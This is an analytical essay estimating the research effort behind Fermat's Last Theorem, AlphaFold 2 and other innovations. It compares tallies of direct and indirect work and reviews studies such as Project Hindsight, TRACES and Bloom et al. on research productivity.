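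This work also helped with problems far from Fermat's. Ideals are now part of ordinary university algebra, and the attempt to measure how badly unique factorisation fails became one source of class field theory, a central part of modern number theory. Moreno describes how Jacques Herbrand, in work published posthumously, applied class field theory to Fermat's theorem, and how the full significance of that work emerged only through Kenkichi Iwasawa and his school. Wiles and Mazur later proved Iwasawa's main conjecture. After five years of work on Fermat's theorem, Wiles reduced the problem to a type of question he knew from that earlier research. The factorisation strategy therefore helped to create the field in which Wiles learned the techniques he needed, although it did not produce the proof itself.

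Wiles's direct effort also helped with other problems. *A Proof of the Full Shimura-Taniyama-Weil Conjecture Is Announced* (Darmon, 2007) reports that by 1999 Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor had announced a proof of the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture for all elliptic curves with rational coefficients.

### Three tallies of the effort

The smallest tally covers only Wiles and Taylor. Wiles spent about eight years on the proof, from 1986 to September 1994, and Taylor joined for part of the last year, for a total of at most nine researcher-years. This is probably a little high, because it assumes full-time work and both also had university duties. It includes Wiles's dead ends and the flawed version of 1993, but no failed attempts by anyone else.

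A second tally covers all work aimed at the theorem since the seventeenth century. No census of that work exists, so the tally relies on guesses about average effort. David Cox, in *Introduction to Fermat's Last Theorem*, divides the history at Euler's death in 1783 and at Frey's paper in 1982. If mathematicians put in a tenth of a researcher-year per year from 1637 to 1783, two per year from then until 1982, and five per year from then until 1994, the total is about 470 researcher-years.

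Amateurs may have spent as much time again. In 1908 a new prize of 100,000 marks drew 621 wrong proofs in its first year, according to Anthropic. If each took a month, that is about 50 researcher-years. If ten times as many arrived over the life of the prize, amateurs add about 520 researcher-years, which brings the total to roughly 1,000. That total could easily be three times too high or too low. It includes most of the failed attempts on Fermat's theorem but leaves out failed work on the ingredients of the proof, such as attempts on the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture by people with no interest in Fermat.

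The third tally, all the work that the proof depends on, varies most with its definition. A narrow version counts only the published pages that the proof uses. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post on the computer-checked proof, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London refers to "thousands of pages" of literature. Wiles and Taylor produced 129 pages in about nine researcher-years, or about 14 pages per researcher-year. If the proof needs 3,000 pages and other authors worked at the same pace, the total is about 210 researcher-years. That pace includes time each author spent on dead ends, but the total leaves out researchers whose work the proof didn't need.

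A broad count includes whole fields. If number theory, algebraic geometry and the relevant parts of analysis together had the equivalent of 200 full-time researchers on average between 1800 and 1994, the total is about 39,000 researcher-years. That includes failed work and a great deal of work unrelated to the proof.

| Tally | Researcher-years | Failed attempts left out |
|---|---|---|
| Wiles and Taylor | about 9 | everyone else's |
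| All work aimed at the theorem | about 1,000 | work on the proof's ingredients by people with other aims |
| Published work that the proof uses | about 200 | all work that the proof does not use |
| All work in the fields behind the proof | about 40,000 | mainly those of amateurs |

The narrow dependence tally covers many more subjects than the tally of direct effort, but it is smaller because it excludes nearly all the failures. For example, in 1983 Gerd Faltings proved, through work on a more general conjecture, that each exponent above 3 allows at most finitely many solutions without a common factor. This was a major advance on Fermat's theorem, but the narrow tally doesn't count it because Wiles's proof doesn't use it.

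If Frey, Serre and Ribet together contributed six researcher-years of direct effort, about 15 of the roughly 1,000 direct researcher-years went into steps of the final proof. Professional direct effort was about 1% of all work in the relevant fields, but this share depends heavily on how one interprets people's aims. Counting just 5% of the work in those fields as direct, on the grounds that Fermat partly inspired it, would add 2,000 researcher-years and triple the second tally.

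None of these totals would have been much use for a forecast in 1986. With 1,000 researcher-years of failed direct effort and a ceiling a thousand times higher, the log-uniform model gives the next nine researcher-years about one chance in 770 of success. But Ribet had just reduced the problem to proving modularity for semistable curves, and the centuries of failed work on Fermat's equation were little evidence of how hard that would be. Much of the professional effort had gone into factorisation, which remained the main way of proving new cases until the 1980s. As in Wu's model, long failure with one approach is mainly evidence against that approach. A forecaster would have done better to start a new count for the modularity problem, though the forecast might still have been pessimistic. According to McLarty, most experts still thought in 1991 that the problem was out of reach.

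### What a computer-checked proof records

The third tally requires knowing what the proof depends on. Citations are a rough guide, since an author may cite a paper for an essential theorem or just for background. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A team of agents running its AI model Claude wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

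The proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, in about 13 million lines of code, and it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Sebastian Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counted 60,475 files in addition to the 8,312 in Mathlib, the community's library of proved mathematics. The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind it, describes as a tree of statements linked by proofs. Each proof declares the other statements it uses. After the run, the team recompiled everything outside the platform to confirm that every statement had a proof and that none of the reasoning was circular.

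A computer-checked proof records logical dependence far more exactly than a bibliography does. Buzzard notes in his Xena post that the main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above. An earlier Lean proof for regular primes, which Kummer's factorisation method can handle, covers the smaller exponents. The complete computer-checked version therefore still uses factorisation, a failed attempt that did not lead to Wiles's proof.

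A dependency record describes only one proof, however, and a theorem can have several. Buzzard leads a project at Imperial College to formalise a more modern proof, which avoids both the Langlands–Tunnell theorem and Ribet's theorem. Whether Tunnell's work should count towards Fermat's Last Theorem therefore depends partly on which proof one examines.

Mazur, Ribet and Wiles proved general theorems, but the Lean version also often proves only the special case that Fermat's theorem requires. Justin Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare selected parts of the code with the literature and found several results that apply only to Frey's curves. The Lean definition of a modular curve requires only matching lists of numbers, while the 1995 exposition that the agents followed uses a geometric definition. Asher did not find a formal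 proof connecting the two. None of this affects the final theorem, but the code can contain much less mathematics than the original mathematicians had to develop.

The size of the formal proof doesn't measure effort either. In a self-assessment that Anthropic published, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and that about a fifth of the lines are copies. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, by Lance Martin and four colleagues (2026), describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. The new version was one-seventh as long, although the historical work behind the theorem was the same.

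The finished graph doesn't show how many hours a step took or why anyone first wanted to prove it, and it leaves out work that didn't end up in the proof. Even in the 11-day run, the agents proved about 30,300 theorems, but the final proof uses only 29,511 of them. Over three and a half centuries of human work, the unused share was surely much larger.

The 11 days do not show that the theorem was never very hard, because the agents already knew the published argument. People wrote no mathematics for them beyond a one-line statement of the goal, but the agents' recorded reasoning refers repeatedly to numbered results in the papers by Wiles, Ribet and others. Buzzard concludes that the work follows the early literature and mathematically "tells us essentially nothing", and Anthropic likewise describes the checking as the new part. The 28.7-hour run had even more help: a sketch of the route,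 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved, and a list of 60 statements to prove, 59 of them intermediate results leading to the theorem. Until the 1990s, nobody knew which intermediate results to aim for, and finding them was a large part of the difficulty.

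## How much of the work behind protein structure prediction was aimed at it?

People trying to predict protein structures probably did less than a tenth, by cost, of the work behind AlphaFold 2, the system Google DeepMind presented in 2020. Laboratory biologists did most of the rest when they determined the structures of particular proteins for their own reasons. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, the total depends mainly on how much of this other work one includes, but here there is a published figure for the cost of the largest item.

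### Predicting a structure and explaining folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The prediction problem is to work out the three-dimensional positions of its atoms from the order of its amino acids alone. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes this as one component of the "protein folding problem" and as an important open question for more than 50 years.

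Another component is explaining how the chain reaches its shape, including which parts fold first and what drives them. AlphaFold 2 does not explain this, and nobody knows in detail how folding happens, according to Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024). Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from the network, but these are stages of its calculation rather than of physical folding.

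The distinction affects the effort count, because researchers who simulate folding to understand it may have little interest in predicting structures. Others have had both aims. In the 1950s, experiments by the biochemist Christian Anfinsen suggested that a protein's sequence alone determines its shape. Many later researchers tried to predict structures by searching for the shape with the lowest energy, but this rarely worked, because their energy formulas were crude and the number of possible shapes was enormous.

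### The ingredients of AlphaFold 2

The system was trained on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of structures that laboratories have determined by experiment. The archive opened in 1971 with seven structures, according to *The role of structural bioinformatics resources*, and had about 140,000 by 2018. Jumper and colleagues say that determining a single structure takes months to years of work.

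Sequences are far easier to obtain, so databases contain billions of them. AlphaFold 2 used several of these databases, including MGnify and the Big Fantastic Database (BFD), which groups 2.2 billion sequences into 66 million families. Both draw heavily on metagenomics, in which researchers sequence all the genetic material in a sample of something such as soil or seawater.

These sequences are useful because of correlated mutations. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often needs a balancing mutation in the other to keep the protein working. Lining up a protein's sequence with those of its relatives gives clues about which parts are close together. Outeiral (2026), in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, traces the idea to 1994. For years it was of little practical use, because two positions can also be correlated when both touch a third. In the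 early 2010s several groups, including those of Chris Sander and Debbie Marks and of David Jones, found statistical methods that separated direct contacts from indirect ones. Knowing even a few contacts between distant parts of the chain greatly narrows the range of possible shapes.

The remaining methods came from computing. Deep learning had already transformed image recognition, and earlier prediction systems used the same techniques by treating the table of correlations as an image. AlphaFold 2 relies more on attention, which became successful in language processing. Attention lets a network calculate how relevant each part of its input is to every other part.

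Given a new protein, AlphaFold 2 searches the databases for related sequences and lines them up. It also looks for known structures of related proteins to use as templates. The network then works with two tables, one of the aligned sequences and one with an entry for each pair of amino acids in the chain. Forty-eight successive blocks update each table from the other, which turns correlated mutations into information about distance.

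The pair table also has to describe a shape that can exist in space. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C, so the blocks adjust each pair using the triangles it forms with other amino acids. A final module starts with all the amino acids at one point and moves and rotates each one separately to form a structure. The system then feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it.

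DeepMind trained the network for about 11 days on 128 cores of tensor processing units, Google's specialised chips for neural networks. The training data included PDB structures released by 30 April 2018. To get more examples, DeepMind used an earlier version of the network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, then trained the final version on a mixture of real structures and high-confidence predictions.

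### Contest results up to 2026

Finally, researchers needed a way to measure progress. Since 1994 a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested prediction methods every two years. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental structures.

According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, prediction accuracy improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and the difficult proteins remained intractable. *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21* reports that in 2018 the first AlphaFold, a completely different model from AlphaFold 2, raised accuracy in the hardest category by more than 20%.

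AlphaFold 2 entered the contest in 2020. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) It scored above 90 on GDT, a common accuracy scale from 0 to 100, for about 70% of the targets. *Where to From Here?* treats scores above 90 as equal to experiment or better. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who had helped to assess the contest, called the result "an astonishing breakthrough" after half a century of sustained effort.

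Predictions for most single proteins can't get much more accurate. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found almost no improvement between the 2022 and 2024 contests, probably because predictions already match experiments as closely as experimental error allows.

Complexes of several proteins are harder to predict. More than 30% of the 2024 targets were highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. The 2026 contest therefore focused on remaining weaknesses such as antibodies bound to their targets, very large proteins and RNA. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes a team led from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin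 that took first place in several categories, including single proteins and complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects the best candidate.

### Removing one component at a time

Jumper and colleagues also measured how much accuracy AlphaFold 2 lost without some of its parts. On the 2020 contest proteins, leaving out the BFD database lowered the mean score by 0.4 points and leaving out the MGnify database by 0.7, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1. Someone who tested each database separately would conclude that neither mattered much, even though BFD adds 5.4 points to a system without MGnify and only 0.4 to one that already has it.

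The averages also obscure large differences between proteins, since most scores hardly changed while a few moved by more than 20 points. This fits the finding that accuracy falls sharply when the system has fewer than about 30 related sequences but improves little beyond 100. Jumper and colleagues ran the same trained networks with fewer databases, so a network trained without the missing sequences might have been more accurate.

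Some parts turned out to be replaceable. The network updates pairs through triangles in two ways, and either one alone still gives accurate structures, although both together do better. Newer systems such as ESMFold and OmegaFold replace the alignment of related sequences with language models trained on protein sequences. This moves much of the computation from searching for related sequences to training, as *Protein Structure Prediction* (2026) explains. But these systems still need protein sequences. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, trained the language model behind ESMFold2 on about 2.8 billion of them.

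In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose AI agents to predict structures from the 2024 contest without help from other neural networks. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 points with access to sequence and structure databases and 24.1 without it. Even the lower score may partly reflect shared biological data. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 can predict the next amino acid in little-studied proteins but not in shuffled versions of them.

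Natural experiments, in which an ingredient happens to be missing, also provide evidence. Deep learning does no better than older methods on RNA, and both do badly when no related structure is available. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably that the PDB has far fewer RNA structures to learn from, though RNA may also be harder in itself. Antibodies bound to their targets are also hard to predict, probably because the two molecules have not evolved together and so lack correlated mutations. These cases support the view that both known structures and correlated mutations were essential for predicting protein structures.

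But none of this measures effort. The network could not have been trained without solved structures or without chips, so a removal test would give each of them credit for the whole result. Yet the structures cost billions of dollars, while Outeiral estimates that the computation needed to train AlphaFold 2 would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices. Similarly, the 0.7 points lost without MGnify don't measure how many people collected its sequences or how long they spent. Measuring that requires looking at budgets and working hours.

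### Three tallies of the cost

The table classifies each ingredient by the main aim of the people who produced it. Most have a part that doesn't fit neatly.

| Ingredient | Main aim | Part that is harder to classify |
|---|---|---|
| Solved structures in the PDB | Other biology | Bulk structure-solving programmes, partly intended to provide templates for prediction |
| Sequence databases | Other biology | BFD, a custom-made collection that several contest teams used |
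| Study of correlated mutations | Prediction | Statistical methods with wider uses |
| CASP contests | Prediction | Target structures, which laboratories solved for their own purposes |
| Deep learning and attention | General-purpose | Network components that DeepMind designed for proteins |
| Specialised chips | General-purpose | None |

A narrow tally covers only the AlphaFold 2 project. The 2021 paper has 34 authors. If they all worked on it full time for the two years between the 2018 and 2020 contests, they spent 68 researcher-years. This is probably too high for the named authors, but it leaves out anyone who helped without being listed. At $500,000 per researcher-year, including overheads and computing for experiments, the project cost about $35 million.

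A middle tally adds everyone else who was trying to predict structures. There is no census of them, but 110 research groups entered the 2024 contest. If an average of 100 groups with three full-time researchers each worked on prediction from 1994 to 2020, and 50 researchers did so from 1970 to 1994, the total is 9,000 researcher-years. At $150,000 per researcher-year, and with AlphaFold 2 added, the tally is about $1.4 billion. This estimate could easily be three times too high or too low.

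The main published figure for the broad tally comes from *RCSB Protein Data Bank*, which estimates that replacing the archive's contents would cost more than $13 billion and describes this as conservative. That is a little over $90,000 for each structure in the archive in 2018. The sequences and the parts of deep learning and chip design that AlphaFold 2 used have no comparable cost estimate, so the total below includes an assumed $2 billion for them.

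| Tally | What it includes | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The AlphaFold 2 project | $35 million |
| Middle | All work aimed at prediction | $1.4 billion |
| Broad | The middle tally, the PDB structures and an allowance for sequences, deep learning and chips | $16.4 billion |

The PDB accounts for about 80% of the broad tally, and direct effort for less than 9%. A lower estimate of the archive's cost hardly changes this. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* suggests a cost of $1–10 billion for an archive of nearly 90,000 structures, and gives a figure of about $70,000 per structure for laboratories that solve them in bulk. At $70,000 each, 140,000 structures would cost $9.8 billion, about three quarters of the total. Even at the bottom of the $1–10 billion range, about $11,000 each, they would cost slightly more than all the direct work.

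These are replacement costs at modern prices, so biologists probably spent more when they first solved the structures. But the archive contains many near-duplicates, and AlphaFold 2 may not have needed all of it. If half the structures would have been enough, the archive's share would fall to about two thirds. Deep learning and the chip industry would be the largest items if all spending on them counted towards protein prediction, but most of that spending produced nothing that AlphaFold 2 used.

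DeepMind paid for none of the archive. Any number of people can use the structures without using them up, and *Structural biology data archiving* puts the cost of storing one permanently at about 1% of the cost of determining it. *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* counts more than 60,000 structural biologists who have contributed. At $150,000 per researcher-year, $13 billion pays for about a year and a half of work from each of them. That seems low for people who often spend years on a single protein, which is another reason to think the $13 billion estimate is conservative.

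The narrow tally would therefore be a poor guide to the cost of solving a similar problem whose data don't yet exist. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company working on AlphaFold's successors, has raised about $2.6 billion from outside investors, roughly 75 times the narrow tally. Much of that is for developing drugs, and the company may not have spent it all. Still, Outeiral sees only marginal improvement since AlphaFold 2, despite far greater resources. He attributes the slowdown mainly to reliance on correlated mutations, and doubts that a shortage of structures is the real obstacle.

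### Was prediction waiting for deep learning?

One might argue that decades of direct effort are poor evidence of how hard the problem was, because the right tool did not exist yet. After more than twenty years of slow progress, a company with expertise in deep learning entered the contest and within two years had nearly solved the problem for single proteins. Its project took perhaps 70 researcher-years, compared with about 9,000 for the whole field. *Starting at Go* calls machine learning the "final and most important ingredient". In Wu's model, the slow progress with energy calculations would mostly be evidence against that method.

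The timing only partly fits this account. Researchers had applied neural networks to protein structure for many years before the networks helped much, and deep learning had been winning image-recognition contests since 2012. Outeiral recalls that hardly anybody in structural biology was using deep learning, in the modern sense, before 2018. This suggests that progress was delayed partly because the field was slow to adopt an existing tool.

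But adopting deep learning earlier might not have been enough. Several groups built networks that predicted structure directly from sequence, and Jumper and colleagues note that these were less accurate than traditional hand-crafted systems. One of them, by Mohammed AlQuraishi, did not use correlated mutations. Some researchers credit most of the progress in predicting contacts during the 2010s to the growth of sequence databases. Better prediction needed enough data and a network that could make good use of them, as well as deep learning in general. The poor results on RNA also suggest this, since RNA researchers have had the same tools for years.

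So the early failures are weak evidence about how hard prediction is with modern networks and a large archive, though better evidence about how hard it was without them. A forecaster in 1995 would have needed to estimate the difficulty without those tools and data, and to have some idea of when they would arrive.

### Did direct effort make deep learning usable?

The opposite argument, that deep learning succeeded only because people working on prediction had provided the data and the contests, is mostly wrong about the data. Biologists chose most of the structures in the PDB for their biological importance, and the sequences also came largely from research with other aims. The programmes around 2000 that solved structures in bulk are a partial exception.

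Direct effort produced the idea of inferring distances from correlated mutations and much of the statistical work that showed it was practical. DeepMind kept the idea but had its network learn the statistics. The direct work took little effort, but AlphaFold 2, at least, would have been hard to build without it.

The CASP contests were direct effort too, although they depended on outside experimental groups, 56 of which supplied the 101 structures that the organisers used as tests in 2024. CASP gave the field a shared measure of success and gave DeepMind a public test that nobody could accuse it of having seen in advance. Deep learning may not have needed CASP, though. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 on more than 10,000 protein chains released after the training cut-off, and found similar accuracy. Anyone with a dated archive of structures could have run such a test without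 a contest, but rival teams might have trusted the result less.

A forecaster using either count would have had little warning of the breakthrough. Suppose they used the log-uniform model at the end of 2018, with a ceiling of a thousand times the effort so far. By the figures above, direct effort was about to grow from 8,400 to 9,000 researcher-years in two years, which gives a 1% chance of a solution in that time. The PDB was growing by about 7% a year. If a broad count grew at the same rate, the chance would be about 2%.

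AlQuraishi made a better forecast by looking at the scores. After the 2018 contest, he wrote that researchers might call the problem solved within four years if the new trend continued, at least for a protein's overall shape, with a mean score of about 85. He saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas. AlphaFold 2 reached 88 in two years, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*.

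## How far back should the tracing of contributions go?

Anyone who traces contributions backwards has to stop somewhere, and where they stop can determine the result. The tally for Fermat's Last Theorem began in 1800 for the fields behind Wiles's proof, and the tally for AlphaFold 2 began in 1970 for attempts to predict protein structures. Those dates are convenient, but nothing in the history of either problem requires them. Mathematicians in 1800 already had centuries of algebra to build on, and biologists could not have used X-rays to determine protein structures until physicists had discovered X-rays.

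In the 1960s, two American government agencies traced the origins of recent technology and reached nearly opposite conclusions about how much of it came from research with no practical aim.

### Two studies with opposite results

*Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) examined whether the US Defense Department's research spending had paid off. It covered 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. Teams of experienced scientists and engineers, mostly from the department, searched the parts of each system for science or technology that its predecessor had not used. They then traced each contribution back from user to source until they reached whoever first had the idea. They called each contribution an "event", meaning a new idea together with the work that first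 tested it.

The teams described 710 events, all of them after 1945. Only 0.3%, or about two events, were undirected science, which scientists do to expand knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. Another 61% were work meant to meet the requirements of a specific system.

An interim report in 1966 alarmed supporters of basic research, and the National Science Foundation, which funds much of it, commissioned its own study. That study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), covers five civilian innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen solid). Some of the tracings go back to the 1850s. The one for ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, continues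 through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and ends with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

About 70% of the TRACES events were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge without special regard for its application. That is 2.3 non-mission events for each event of another kind, compared with one undirected event for about every 330 others in Hindsight. The two ratios differ by a factor of nearly 800.

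### Where the gap comes from

Hindsight's time window explains part of the difference. Most of its systems went into development in the 1950s or early 1960s, so a search that went back only to 1945 covered the previous 10 to 20 years. This was often too short to capture undirected research. In Hindsight's data, directed basic research took about nine years to go from conception to use in a system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more.

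The dates in TRACES allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Twenty years before an innovation, 70% of its non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38% of its mission-oriented events. Suppose we start with 100 TRACES events, 70 of them non-mission, and drop those that happened more than 20 years before the innovation. The non-mission events fall to 21. The other 30 fall to about 19 if they were all mission-oriented research, or stay at 30 if they were all later development work. The non-mission share drops from 70% to between 41% and 53%. With a ten-year window, it would be between 26% and 48%. A short window reduces the ratio of non-mission to other events by a factor of between two and seven, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

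The studies' categories explain more of the difference between their findings. Hindsight counted research as undirected only if it started from a scientist's own observation and ended with a report to other scientists. Research that started from a stated problem was directed, however fundamental it was. Many systems relied on advances in information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propellants and transistors. Most of that scientific work was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew weapon designers' problems well, so hardly any of it can have counted as undirected. TRACES reserved its "mission" category for research with a specific application in mind, and might have classed some of the same work as non-mission.

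About 9% of Hindsight's events were science of any kind. Treating them all as non-mission research would raise Hindsight's ratio by a factor of about 33. This is probably too generous, since some of the science served a specific application. But separate teams classified the events for each TRACES innovation and had a lot of discretion, so they might also have included some work that Hindsight called technology, such as developing a new material.

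| Difference between the studies | Approximate share of the 800-fold gap |
|---|---|
| Time window | 2 to 7 times |
| Categories | 33 times |
| Baseline and choice of cases | 4 to 11 times |

The last row is what remains after dividing by the other two. All three figures are rough, partly because they rest on the assumption that contributions to weapons followed the same time pattern as contributions to the TRACES innovations.

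The baseline and the choice of cases are hard to separate. Hindsight mostly examined improved versions of existing equipment and credited only what was new, so the amount of new technology it counted depended on the size of the improvement. For example, moving from the Honest John rocket to the Lance missile took more new technology than moving from Minuteman I to Minuteman II. TRACES examined inventions that had no close predecessor and stopped at their first use, so it included their scientific origins but left out the engineering that later improved them.

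The Polaris A-1 missile shows how much earlier work a baseline can exclude. The launch tubes and the method of ejecting the missile came mainly from pre-1945 torpedo technology, and part of the missile's suspension came from the gear that stops aircraft on landing. A submarine could not have launched the missile without such work, but a study of new post-war technology leaves out the torpedo work. Raymond Isenson, who directed Hindsight, knew that this applied to science too. He thought it unlikely that anyone could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics, and warned readers not to use the results to judge the value of the whole base of scientific knowledge.

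These shares count events without weighting them by effort, although Hindsight also collected figures on what events cost. An event might be one person's idea or years of work by a large laboratory, and the transistor counts the same as a minor improvement in a torpedo. Each team also had only about three months per system, and Isenson thought a more exhaustive search could have found two to three times as many events as the 710 identified. Most importantly, both studies started from successes, so they could not find research that led nowhere, which an effort count should include.

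### A medical study that nobody could repeat

Two American medical researchers, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, objected to using Hindsight's conclusions as a guide for medical research. In 1976 they published a study in *Science*. Doctors and specialists helped them choose the ten most important recent advances in treating the heart, blood vessels and lungs. With consultants, they then listed 137 "essential bodies of knowledge" that had to exist before these advances were possible. The list for open-heart surgery includes anticoagulants, blood groups, asepsis, nutrition and wound healing, none of which is specific to the heart.

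From about 4,000 articles, Comroe and Dripps selected 529 that they considered essential to at least one advance. Of these key articles, 41% were not clinically oriented, meaning that they never suggested any connection with a human disorder. The share ranged from 16% for polio prevention to 56% for new diagnostic methods.

They also found that 62% of the key research was basic. They counted a study as basic if the researcher was trying to find the mechanism behind an effect, even in the hope of curing a disease. Clinically oriented work of this kind makes up 25 of the 62 percentage points. The 41% figure is more useful for an effort count because it concerns what researchers were trying to do, but it probably understates adjacent effort. If a study of tuberculosis later helped heart surgeons, it counted as clinically oriented, although its author had not been working on heart surgery.

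In *From Bedside to Bench*, Grant, Green and Mason (2003) tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They asked health professionals to vote for the most important advances, and 45% of the 1,758 people they contacted in the final round replied. They chose five advances to study: mechanical ventilation, artificial replacements for surfactant (a substance that stops the air sacs in the lungs from collapsing), steroids for mothers at risk of giving birth early, intravenous feeding, and ultrasound.

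The attempt failed over how to define the "essential bodies of knowledge". A strict definition always produced the same general path, from a basic discovery through animal and human trials to medical practice. A looser one extended the search into statistics, engineering and research methods, with no clear place to stop. For example, a human trial of steroids had appeared in 1972, but doctors did not fully adopt the treatment until someone combined the results of several trials many years later. The statistical methods for combining trials were therefore arguably essential too. Grant and colleagues also found no systematic way to decide which articles were "key", so another team could easily have chosen different ones. They concluded that the original study, as Comroe and Dripps reported it, was not repeatable, reliable or valid.

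The history of the steroid treatment shows why such judgements are difficult. In 1969 a researcher called Liggins published a study of pregnant sheep in which steroid hormones triggered early labour. The lambs' lungs were unexpectedly well filled with air, while many untreated lambs died of breathing problems. Nobody could have predicted that this would lead to a treatment for premature babies. A search in 1985 limited to the preceding 20 years would have found the sheep study, but the same search in 1995 would have missed it, although its importance to the treatment had not changed.

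### Four generations of citations

Grant and colleagues replaced expert judgement with a mechanical rule. For each advance, they searched a citation database for papers from 1995 to 1999. They ranked every reference in those papers by how often the papers cited it, and kept the top 5%. They repeated this twice more, which gave four generations of papers. The median publication date of the oldest generation was 13 to 21 years earlier than that of the newest.

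They used a standard classification of journals to tell basic research from clinical research. They reported that between 2% and 21% of the papers were basic after four generations, although their data show 23% for the steroid treatment. This is far below the 62% that Comroe and Dripps found, but much of the difference may come from the method. Every paper in a journal gets the same classification, and more than a third of the papers appeared in unclassified journals. For replacement surfactant, 21% of the oldest papers were basic, or 39% of those in classified journals.

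Keeping only the top 5% may also have favoured clinical work. The 321 recent papers on surfactant cited 5,402 different papers, of which 306 were kept. A paper cited by many surfactant specialists would usually be kept, whereas a physics paper behind one of their instruments might have only one or two citations. Citation frequency within a field is a reasonable measure of relevance to that field's current work, but a poor one for general-purpose tools.

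How far back the tracing went mattered more for some advances than for others. For surfactant, the share of basic papers rose from 8% in the newest generation to 21% in the oldest, and for steroids it rose from 11% to 23%. Both shares were still rising when the tracing stopped, so another generation might have given a higher figure. For ultrasound and intravenous feeding, the share stayed between 2% and 6% in every generation. Stopping after four generations is therefore easier to defend for these two, though the gaps in the journal classification affect them as well.

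### Counting a whole field's spending

Economists avoid tracing individual contributions by comparing everything a field spends on research, including research that fails, with the field's progress. The best-known study of this kind, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), defines research productivity as the percentage growth of some output divided by the number of researchers working on it. Where only spending figures are available, the study divides spending by the wage of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

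Their main example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which is steady growth of 35% a year. In their baseline estimate, the research effort behind it rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since growth did not speed up, research productivity fell by the same factor.

The result depends on which research counts. The data cover 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, many of which also worked on other products. The narrow measure multiplies each firm's research spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. This share serves as a relevance weight and can change from year to year. Intel's fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. The broad measure includes all research by semiconductor firms and uses patent shares only for conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung. Some versions also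 halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that make other kinds of chip.

| Research counted towards Moore's Law | Fall in productivity, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Narrow | 8 times |
| Narrow, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 11 times |
| Baseline | 18 times |
| Broad, with conglomerates and some newer firms at half weight | 26 times |
| Intel alone, narrow | 347 times |
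| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352 times |

The last two figures are poor guides to the whole industry's effort. Intel was a new company in 1971 and accounted for only 0.4% of the research spending that Bloom and colleagues counted that year. It later grew partly by taking over the role of earlier firms such as Fairchild, which is no longer well known. Counting only today's leading firms therefore greatly understates past effort. Without these two figures, the estimates still range from 8 to 26, a wide spread for a field with good records.

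Counting more kinds of research can also reverse the result, as it does for cotton yields. Between 1969 and 2009, research on cotton seeds increased 10.6-fold, and research productivity fell by a factor of 3.8. Total effort increased only 1.7-fold if research on crop protection, such as pesticides and herbicides, is also counted. Cotton yields were growing almost three times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, so on this wider count productivity rose by about two thirds. For corn, the wider count reduces the fall in productivity from a factor of 52 to a factor of 12.

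The wider total grew more slowly because crop-protection research was already large in 1969. Unless crop-protection research later shrank, seed research made up at most about 7% of the combined total that year, so even a tenfold increase in seed research added little. Including crop protection seems right here, because yield depends on keeping the plants alive as well as on the quality of the seed. Someone asking how hard it is to breed better cotton would have a reason to leave it out, but would then need a measure of yield that excludes the effect of pesticides.

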